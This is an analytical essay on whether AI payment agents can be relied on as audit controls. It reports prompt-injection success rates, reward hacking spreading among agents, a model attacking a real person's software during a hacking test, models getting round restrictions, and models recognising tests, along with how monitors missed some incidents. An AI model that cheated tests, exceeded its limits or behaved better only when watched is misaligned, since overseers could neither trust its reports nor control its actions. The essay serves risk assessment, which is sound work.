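Earlier tests allowed more attempts. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been about 38% and 99%. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8%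 of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding task, none of 200 attempts on the same model succeeded, so a rate measured on one task may mean little for another.

The formula for independent attempts therefore overstates the danger when some targets resist every attack in a fixed set, and can understate it when the attacker learns from each refusal. The September test of browser agents can't show how much such learning increases the danger, because its attackers had prepared against a different model.

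OpenAI reports how often its models resist attacks instead of how often attacks succeed. The two models in its October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), scored 97.13% and 95.80% on indirect prompt injection tests that used an automated attacker, according to 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The models therefore failed roughly 3% and 4% of the tests. An auditor would need to know how many attempts each test allowed to turn these scores into an expected loss or compare them with Anthropic's.

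Resistance to attack has improved quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in an earlier set of 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has nevertheless warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved at the level of the model because, in Superalign's summary, current architectures can't reliably separate data from instructions. A language model receives both the company's orders and the supplier's invoice as text, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will follow only the orders. According to The Decoder, OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025. Falling attack success rates don't contradict either statement, because a developer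 can make successful attacks rare without being able to show that none remain. On this evidence, a model's resistance to prompt injection could be a useful probabilistic control, but the company shouldn't rely on it alone to stop a hidden instruction from triggering a $10 million payment.

### Two safeguards can miss the same invoices

The company could add a second model to check the agent's decisions. If each misses 5% of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or one of the year's 400 bad requests. If they share a weakness, such as accepting any well-made delivery note, both could miss the same 5%, or 20 requests. Even a correlation of 0.2 between their mistakes would raise the share that both miss to about 1.2%, or nearly five requests a year.

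The company can measure the overlap by giving the second model only bad invoices that the agent has approved. If the second model misses 40% of those, the two together miss 5% × 40% = 2% of all bad invoices, eight times what they would miss if their mistakes were unrelated.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to limit the risk without assuming that failures are independent. The software sits between an agent and its tools. Before each action, it calculates the highest probability that the action would break a security policy, given what is known about each part, and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

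In one example, an agent removes confidential details from a file, merges the result with a second file and sends it to an outside supplier. There is a 90% chance that the first file is sensitive and a 20% chance that the second is. The tool that removes the details fails 10% of the time. Information leaks if the first file is sensitive and the tool fails, or if the second file is sensitive. If the events are independent, the chance of a leak is:

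(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 27.2%

But the tool may fail only when the first file is sensitive, which raises the 9% chance of both happening to 10%. Those leaks may also never coincide with a sensitive second file, in which case there is no overlap to subtract. The worst case is therefore 10% + 20% = 30%. A company that blocks any action with at least a 30% chance of a leak would stop this one, but would allow it if the company assumed the events were independent.

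Assuming that failures are independent can greatly understate the failure rate. If a tool has a 10% failure rate and the agent runs it twice on the same file, that assumption gives a combined rate of 1%. But a tool that overlooks a name on the first run will probably overlook it on the second, so the rate may still be 10%. A company that asks two copies of one model to check the same invoice has much the same problem.

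An exact calculation has to cover every combination of events, and the number of combinations doubles with each added event. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use only the probabilities of single events and pairs, so their result may be higher than the true worst case but can't be lower. Their calculation took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on two collections of recorded agent sessions.

With the limit set at 20%, the method blocked every unsafe action in both collections and no safe ones. A simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% of the unsafe actions in one collection and 88% in the other. However, the researchers counted an action as unsafe if its worst-case probability was too high, whether or not anything leaked, and they generated the tools' failure rates at random. The results therefore show that the calculation works, but they don't measure how many real leaks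 it would prevent.

Assuming independence can also exaggerate risk. Positive correlation raises the chance that two safeguards both fail, but it lowers the chance that at least one of several files is sensitive. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues specified that files tended to be sensitive together, up to 39% of the simulation's blocks were unnecessary.

The method has two limits that matter for payments. It assumes that attackers can't affect how often the tools fail, but a fraudster would try to do so. Its worst-case estimate also becomes useless over a long task. If an agent merges 20 documents, each with a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that at least one is sensitive is 100%, compared with 64% if they are independent. The software would then block almost everything unless the company had evidence about how the documents were related.

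### One model in a thousand places

Suppose fraudsters send out 1,000 copies of a new forgery, each for $8,000 and each to a different clerk. If every clerk has an independent 5% chance of missing it, the clerks will pay about 50 of the copies, and almost certainly fewer than 75. The expected loss is $400,000.

Now suppose the forgeries go to 1,000 copies of a model that always treats this forgery the same way, and there is a 5% chance that the model has a blind spot for it. The expected loss is still $400,000, but the company has a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing $8 million. A tolerable failure rate based on average losses would be the same in both cases. A limit on each payment wouldn't prevent the $8 million loss, because no single payment is large. The company would need to cap the total that its agents can release in a day.

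Real cases fall between these extremes. Clerks who had the same training may miss the same errors, while copies of a model with variable output may give different answers. The company can also correct every copy at once when it finds a fault, which it can't do with a thousand clerks. But it has to find the fault before the copies have processed the day's invoices.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

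Copies can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments and fixed the designs and predictions in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each new round. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is judged.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Its instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told it to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test. In most experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it.

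| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contained only honest work | 4% |
| Record contained a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contained a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Some agents cheated without an example to copy. Of 68 agents with no earlier work to read, 4 cheated. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 did. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of an earlier cheat only reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

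To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code carried an "accepted" label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%. But in a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if a check had accepted the cheat, compared with 20% if the same cheat had no label.

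Whether agents kept cheating depended on the set-up. In one experiment, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

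About 80% of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This doesn't show that Claude models are immune, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Most of the first cheats were planted, and the experiments used only programming problems.

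Similar behaviour has appeared outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One found a flaw in the proof-checking software, and its false proofs entered a shared library that automatically stored every proof the software accepted. Other agents found them there while looking for good techniques, and the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. In another incident, agents seem to have picked up bad behaviour from a message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about this example, because the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

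This is strong evidence that a failure rate measured on one agent may not hold in a group. An auditor who tested each of Vaid's agents alone would have found a 7% failure rate and missed the 94% rate in the group. The evidence is weaker for payments, where nobody has run the same experiment. But a company that lets its agents consult past approvals has given them a similar shared record, and it should test them with a wrongly approved invoice already in that record.

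### How auditors deal with people who intend to deceive

Supporters of probabilistic controls can reply that auditors have always dealt with people who lie, try again and conspire. A second signature on a cheque counts as a control even though two managers might collude. This answers the claim that a safeguard is not a control if an attacker might beat it.

Audit standards don't justify using the ordinary error rate for attacks. When fraud is possible, the PCAOB requires auditors to do more than enlarge the sample. The audit team must discuss how someone could commit and hide a fraud, setting aside any belief that the company's managers are honest, and must presume that revenue carries a risk of fraud. In every audit, it must also examine accounting entries and look for bias in estimates, because executives can override controls that work on everyone else.

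Auditors also judge accidental and deliberate failures differently. A control may still pass after a clerk makes a careless mistake, but fraud by a senior manager, however small the sum, is an indicator of a material weakness because it casts doubt on everything else that manager could access.

The equivalent for the payments agent would be to report two figures: the failure rate on ordinary bad requests, such as honest mistakes about who is on the list, and the success rate of skilled testers who can choose their own invoices, learn from each refusal and make a stated number of attempts. A 1% failure rate on ordinary bad requests couldn't make up for testers nearly always getting through by the fiftieth attempt.

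The comparison with fraud is weakest for shared failures. When a company separates duties, the person who adds a supplier can't also approve its payments, so fraud takes two people who trust each other and are willing to risk their jobs. But the same invoice can fool two copies of a model without any collusion. Using a different model for the second check may help, although the browser attacks that testers developed against Claude Opus 4.7 also worked on some of its successors.

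Auditors handle a similar problem by getting evidence from a source the suspect can't tamper with. To verify a bank balance, they can ask the bank directly instead of relying on the company's copy of the statement. A company whose agent receives an invoice with new bank details can do the same by phoning the supplier on the number already on file.

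## Whether the system tested is the system in use

A test measures the agent as it was on the day of the test. Suppose the company plants 299 bad invoices in September and the agent refuses them all. To rely on that result in December, the company has to assume that nothing important has changed since and that the agent treats real invoices the way it treated the planted ones.

Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, the auditor's opinion on a company's financial-reporting controls concerns one date, normally the year-end. An auditor who also wants to rely on those controls when auditing the accounts needs evidence about the rest of the year. The two purposes can lead to different conclusions about the same agent. Suppose it misses 1% of bad requests until the end of September, when the vendor replaces the model with one that misses 6%. With 100 bad requests a quarter, the company makes about three bad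 payments in the first nine months and six in the final quarter. The miss rate for the whole year is 2.25%, inside the 2.5% tolerance calculated earlier, but the rate on 31 December is 6%, well outside it.

If a company replaces a control during the year, the auditor can give an opinion on controls at year-end by testing only the new one, if it has run long enough to test. The auditor still has to test the old control if it matters to the audit of the accounts. The PCAOB doesn't discuss whether a new version of a model is a new control. The cautious course is to treat it as one, because an update can change how the agent handles any invoice.

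### Change control for a model

Change control means that nobody alters a system without a record, a test and an approval. This is ordinary IT practice for the payee gate, and it allows auditors to benchmark such controls. For the agent, the company first has to pin the version by fixing exactly which model runs, with which settings, instructions, tools and reference documents. If the company rents the model, it needs the vendor to promise in the contract to keep that version available and to give notice before withdrawing it. The contract should also cover products that pass some requests to another model, as Anthropic's browser agent did in the tests of hidden instructions.

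Before each change, the company would run regression tests, a fixed set of cases that the old version handled correctly. A small set reliably finds only large problems. If an update raises the failure rate to 10%, 20 planted invoices have an 88% chance of revealing at least one failure. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance is 64%. The company should also write some new invoices each time, since a developer who knows the old ones may have adjusted the system to pass them.

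How much to retest depends on the change.

| What changes | What the earlier tests still support | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Very little | Repeat the full set of planted invoices before using the new version |
| The company rewrites the agent's instructions | Possibly most of the result, but nobody can tell by reading the new wording | Run the regression tests, and the full set if the new wording affects refusals |
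| The agent gains a tool, such as the power to edit suppliers' bank details | Its handling of the old task | Write new tests for the new power, and restrict it until the agent passes |
| Suppliers or fraudsters start sending different invoices | Its handling of the old kinds | Plant invoices modelled on recent ones |
| The refusal rate moves and nobody knows why | Unclear | Find the cause, starting with the vendor's change log |

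Pinning the version does nothing about new kinds of invoice, because the software stays the same while its work changes.

### From the last test to the end of the year

Auditors often test controls before the year-end and then collect "roll-forward" evidence about the remaining months. How much they need depends on the control and its risks, the strength of the earlier results, the time left and the chance that something significant has changed. When the risk is low, the PCAOB allows auditors to rely on inquiry alone.

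The auditor might only need to talk to the IT department about the payee gate. For the agent, the auditor could compare the version number recorded with each payment since September against the pinned version, read the vendor's notices, and have the company plant a new batch of invoices in December. If the version is unchanged, the new batch mainly has to cover new kinds of fraud. If the vendor replaced the model in October, the September result is evidence about a model the company no longer uses.

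A late change is harder to deal with. If the vendor replaces the model on 20 December, only about a dozen real bad requests will arrive before year-end. Unlike a newly hired clerk, the agent can process 299 planted invoices in an afternoon, but an auditor could still reasonably hesitate to accept one afternoon's tests as evidence of how the new version handles ordinary work.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

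Makers of medical devices used to have to apply to the FDA again for each significant change to their AI software. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to accept a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024, and issued the current version in August 2025.

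A plan has three parts. Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays and wants to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners.

- **The description of modifications** lists the planned changes. Here, the company will retrain the model on images from new scanners.
- **The modification protocol** sets out how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The company might require a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 85%. The test images must be independent of the training images and should generally come from different hospitals.
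- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks. Retraining might improve results on new scanners and worsen them on old ones, so the company would explain how it will detect that.

A retrained version that reaches the pass marks can go on sale without further review, even if the change could significantly affect safety. The plan can also cover software that updates itself. But if the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it generally has to apply again, because that changes what the device is for. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, the planned changes must be specific, limited and verifiable, and stay within the intended use. Other countries may adopt such plans too. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has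 finalised a document on how to do so.

The law includes a useful protection against gradual decline. When another maker seeks clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a change plan, it must use the version from before any changes were made under that plan. A company with a payments agent could likewise compare every update with the version it originally approved. If it instead let each update be one percentage point worse than the last, five updates could raise the failure rate from 1% to 6% without failing a test.

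The company could write a similar plan for its agent. It might allow new instructions about invoice formats and minor updates from the vendor, as long as the agent refuses all 299 fresh planted invoices in a test and wrongly refuses no more than 1% of good ones. Letting the agent approve new suppliers would fall outside the plan. Auditors have to stay independent, so management would approve the plan and the auditor would test whether the company had followed it. This is better than freezing a model for years or accepting every update on trust. However, an FDA plan is meant for a device maker that controls when its software changes. A company that rents its model may not have that control, and a plan can't help with an update the company doesn't know about.

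### When a model recognises the test

Even an unchanged model may behave differently when its inputs suggest that it is being tested, much as a clerk may take more care while an auditor is watching. The test then shows that the model can behave as required, but not whether it does so in ordinary use.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model tried to attack a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI, 2026). AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and ran the test without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5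 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the person as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident to find out whether that belief explained the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step and replaced its misleading words, such as "persona", with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the person was real and unconnected with the test, and that the model was on the real internet.

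Each model resumed the task from the edited summary 225 times, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification. Another AI system invented the replies to the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers asked the model directly about the person and the limits of the task.

The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack without stopping it from attacking. With about four of them, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16, it still went ahead with the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section ordering it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25. The explicit order therefore worked far better than the clarifications alone, though with so few runs the true rate of attacks under that order could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

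Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question they were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

This is strong evidence against relying on a model's answers about its own conduct. It is weaker evidence about payments, because every scenario was a hacking exercise, where attacking something is part of the task. The researchers also put the clarifications in a summary, while a company would normally put limits in the agent's main instructions.

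### Better behaviour or better detection of tests

AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often they would attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to complete an attack | Main reason in its reasoning for not completing one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
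| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

An auditor who looked only at the middle column would give GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 the same result. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack more often when the attack is easier. Similarly, a payments agent might hold a false invoice because the bank details were incomplete, then pay it once the fraudster had filled them in.

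The newer Anthropic models look much better than Mythos 5, but they also mentioned far more often in their output that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

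A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use if it concludes that its surroundings are simulated and nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the replies to its commands were fabricated. Its 32% rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people, while the low figures for the newer Claude models may understate how often they would. Because these errors run in opposite directions, an auditor can't correct for both by adding one safety margin.

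Models sometimes reach the same conclusion during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% for such reasoning in OpenAI's internal use, which the company published in September 2026. At that rate, the payments agent would suspect a simulation in about 1,500 of its 200,000 real requests a year, including about three of the 400 bad ones.

Researchers disagree about how much test awareness changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one 2026 study in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its answers, and another in which awareness of being tested made the open model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. The absence of such remarks also proves little, because *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that a model that has learned about safety tests in training may score as safer without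 ever mentioning them.

For the company, the possible error is large. Suppose the agent recognises a share a of the planted invoices as tests and always refuses those, but pays a share p of the rest. The measured failure rate is then:

measured rate = (1 − a) × p

If the agent recognises 80% of the test invoices and handles those correctly, but fails on 5% of the invoices it takes for real, its failure rate in the test will be 1%. Even a clean result on 299 invoices would include only about 60 that the agent took for real, so it would rule out a failure rate of 5%, but not 1%. The company can't correct the figure because it doesn't know what share of the test invoices the agent recognises.

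### Which of the auditor's remedies work on a model

Because some staff behave better under inspection, auditors arrive unannounced, vary the timing of their tests, and examine records of work done when nobody was watching.

An unannounced visit surprises a clerk because the clerk doesn't know the date, but a model can look for signs of a test in every request. To hide a test, the company would have to send planted invoices through the normal mailbox, under the names of plausible suppliers, and stop any payment after the agent has released it. Details elsewhere in the system could still give the test away. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in a sealed test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators, despite precautions. An unannounced test can therefore surprise a model only if the company can make it look like ordinary work, and this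 will get harder as models improve.

Varying the test dates does little against test awareness, because a model with fixed parameters and no memory of earlier requests won't learn the schedule from past tests. But irregular tests can still catch a vendor's unannounced update. Varying the content matters more, since a model may have seen published tests in training.

Records of live operation provide the evidence that best applies to the system in use. If the agent can't edit the log, an invoice it paid in October stays recorded as paid. An auditor can compare its past payments with the approved list, or ask suppliers and warehouse staff about a sample of deliveries. But false invoices are well hidden, and so rare that a random sample of 2,000 requests would contain about one.

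Software can search far more records than people can, but it can miss things. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious. But Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's routine monitoring would probably have missed one of the incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. So whoever reviews the payments agent's log should check each payment against outside evidence, such as proof of delivery, before reading the agent's explanation.

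Models also allow a remedy that is impossible with staff. A tester can return a model to an earlier decision, change one fact and rerun the decision 25 times, as AISI did with Mythos 5. A company could similarly give its agent 300 bad invoices in their original form and the same 300 with any signs of a test removed. If the agent paid three of the originals and 18 of the altered versions, the company would know that its usual test was too easy and should use the higher error rate of 6%.

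The disguised invoices might still contain clues the company hadn't noticed, so an equal result on both sets would not prove the agent had been fooled. Replaying a decision also requires the model version that made it. An auditor who questions a December payment in February can replay the decision only if the vendor still offers December's model.

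## Whether a model's alignment can be relied on as a control

Planted invoices, disguised tests and a retest after every update can show how often one version of the payments agent refuses one kind of bad request. But when developers call a model aligned, they usually mean that it will act as intended even in situations nobody has tested. COSO, the PCAOB and the AICPA have not said how to classify such a tendency among a company's safeguards, so anyone classifying it has to argue from those bodies' general definitions.

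COSO divides internal control into five components, and alignment could belong to either of two. Control activities are the actions that carry out management's policies, such as checking a payee against a list. The control environment is the setting in which staff carry out those actions, including their integrity and the board's oversight. But alignment might not be part of internal control at all. It might only be a property of the model, just as low flammability is a property of the goods in a warehouse and not a fire precaution like the sprinklers.

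### Alignment as a control activity

A control activity needs an objective, an owner and some way to tell when it has failed. The agent's refusal to pay approved suppliers for work they never did can meet all three conditions. The objective is specific, and the company can measure failures by planting false invoices. Ownership is less obvious, because the vendor trained the refusal and the company can't retrain it. But the head of accounts payable can act as the owner, since they can decide what the agent may release, read the test results and switch the agent off. Companies own the controls in other purchased software in much the same way.

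The claim that a model is aligned doesn't meet these conditions. Nobody can list the occasions on which general alignment is needed, or therefore calculate how often it fails when needed. Developers publish other figures instead. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual responses).

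The figure of 0.01% of all completions has the same weakness as counting the agent's errors per payment. If a restriction stood in the model's way in only one completion in 1,000, that rate would mean the model got round one restriction in ten. The figure also leaves out any cases the monitoring missed. In coding tests where the testers supplied the start of the model's output, the same model took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time. The two results don't conflict, because destructive actions and circumvented restrictions are different failures, but a customer who saw only the smaller figure would get a misleading impression.

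An auditor could therefore accept a particular trained refusal as a control activity, but not alignment in general.

### Alignment as part of the control environment

Auditors already consider general good character. The PCAOB requires them to evaluate the control environment, including the integrity and ethical values of top management. It says some parts of that environment have an important but indirect effect on whether a company catches misstatements. A good environment can reduce how much an auditor tests other controls, but the auditor can't skip the bank reconciliation just because the treasurer is honest.

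General alignment fits this role fairly well. An auditor judges integrity from how people have behaved and how the company responded to past lapses, and could judge a model from its developer's record of incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) provides part of such a record. It describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Fortune covered the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

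Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. An auditor would credit the company for disclosing the incidents and for that response, and would also note that it dealt with the immediate risk by removing the models' access rather than by trusting them to behave better.

The comparison with staff is weaker in one respect, because a model's conduct can depend heavily on the setting. In September, Anthropic assessed four hacking-test incidents and found that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The models broke into real systems, but Anthropic notes that they kept to the assigned exercise, never tried to hide their actions, and sometimes tried to stop. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody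 tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

An auditor who catches a manager in one dishonest act doubts everything else that manager could have influenced. If Anthropic is right, this rule would be too harsh for a model. But a model's good conduct in ordinary work is weak evidence of how it will behave in an unusual case, such as a month-end when it can finish its payments only by getting round a limit.

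### Alignment as a property of the thing being controlled

The payments agent is supposed to stop false invoices, but it could also do harm itself, for example by altering a supplier's record to clear a backlog. Its trained refusal is a safeguard against a fraudster's invoice. Its alignment can't be a safeguard against its own misconduct, because a misaligned agent is one in which that safeguard is already missing. IEC 62304 similarly counts only safeguards outside a medical device's software.

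Whether a model's alignment counts as a control depends on which failure the company wants to prevent. An agent's refusals can be a control against outside fraud if their rate has been measured, but the controls against the agent's own misconduct have to be outside the agent.

The choice also affects who gets the blame for a failure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of the company by the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin. One concerns a letter to Congress that described the hacking incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. If the barrier around the test was the only control, the misconfiguration explains the whole failure. If Anthropic was also counting on the model to stop once it reached a real system, two safeguards failed. The company later backed away from the letter, and its chief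 executive Dario Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better. Anthropic's September assessment described Claude's actions as misaligned.

A company also has to avoid counting alignment twice. The mistake is easy to make in the PCAOB's audit risk model, which multiplies inherent risk (the risk before any controls) by control risk. If an agent refuses 95% of the 400 requests it gets each year to pay unapproved payees, the company might set inherent risk at 5% because the agent rarely makes bad payments, then also count its refusals as a control that misses only 5%. Multiplying the two gives 0.25%, or one bad payment a year, when the agent makes 20.

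If auditors count alignment as part of inherent risk, they also have less reason to test it, because they estimate inherent risk from what they know of the business but must test a control before relying on it. Treating alignment as only a property of the agent may therefore seem stricter than treating it as a control but lead to weaker evidence, unless the auditor ignores alignment altogether.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case

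Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a detailed attempt to justify some reliance on the alignment of whole models. In the part on catastrophic harm from misalignment, Anthropic makes eight main claims, some about what its models can do, some about how they are likely to behave and some about outside safeguards.

Anthropic considers those safeguards only "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from misalignment that is unknown and pervasive (affecting the model's behaviour across settings), compared with "likely" for most of the other internal threats. Its evidence about alignment therefore matters most where its other safeguards are weakest. It gives four arguments that severe misalignment of this kind is absent, drawn from earlier models, from adversarially designed training, from how it trained the current models and from its alignment tests. Anthropic says that each argument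 makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

That step is sound only if the arguments don't share a weakness. Suppose each one reduces the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of four. Four independent arguments would reduce them by a factor of 256, but four that depended on the same mistaken assumption might reduce them by only a factor of four. Test awareness is an obvious candidate for a shared weakness, since it could distort both the current tests and what the company believes about earlier models. Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its case. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had raised the same problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6.

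METR staff also reviewed the August report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

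In audit terms, this is like concluding that a clerk won't steal $10 million because the clerk can't open the safe. That may be a good reason not to worry this year, but it isn't evidence that the clerk is honest, and it stops applying when the clerk learns the combination. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If capabilities keep growing at that pace, Anthropic will soon need much better evidence about alignment and safeguards to reach the same conclusion.

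The review is also of little use for assessing the payments agent. Jurkovic and colleagues were judging the risk of catastrophe, and an agent could pay every convincing false invoice without coming close to causing one. If a vendor offered the review as evidence about payments, that evidence would relate to a different control objective.

### Safeguards that watch the model

A developer that can't prove its model is aligned can still add safeguards around it. After the hacking-test incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for signs that a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a compensating control, since it limits the damage when the model's alignment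 has failed. But the classifier is also a trained model and will miss some attempts, so an auditor would want to know its failure rate too.

Other monitors examine the model's internal activity. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers before it produces any text, and researchers can partly translate those numbers into words. This could help with an agent whose stated reasons are not its real ones. If the agent gave "delivery confirmed" as its reason for a payment but its internal activity suggested it had found no delivery record, a monitor could hold the payment.

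*Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, Anthropic, December 2026) reports that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving practical. Anthropic already runs monitors built on these tools in production, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are therefore candidates for a second control with its own measured failure rate. A company that rents its agent would normally have to rely on the vendor to run them, because it can't see the model's internal activity.

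### Who is in a position to check

Auditors have long had to be independent of the company they audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that this is no longer enough when AI systems audit other AI systems. It grades three kinds of independence from 0 to 3, and the lowest of the three is the grade for the whole audit.

The first kind of independence is the auditor's independence from the company, which ranges from self-review to an auditor with enforceable rights of access whom someone other than the company appoints and pays. The second is technological, because a checker built on the same family of models as the agent may have the same blind spots. The third is the independence of the evidence. An agent's own account of its work gets the lowest grade, and records that neither the agent nor its provider could have fabricated get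 the highest.

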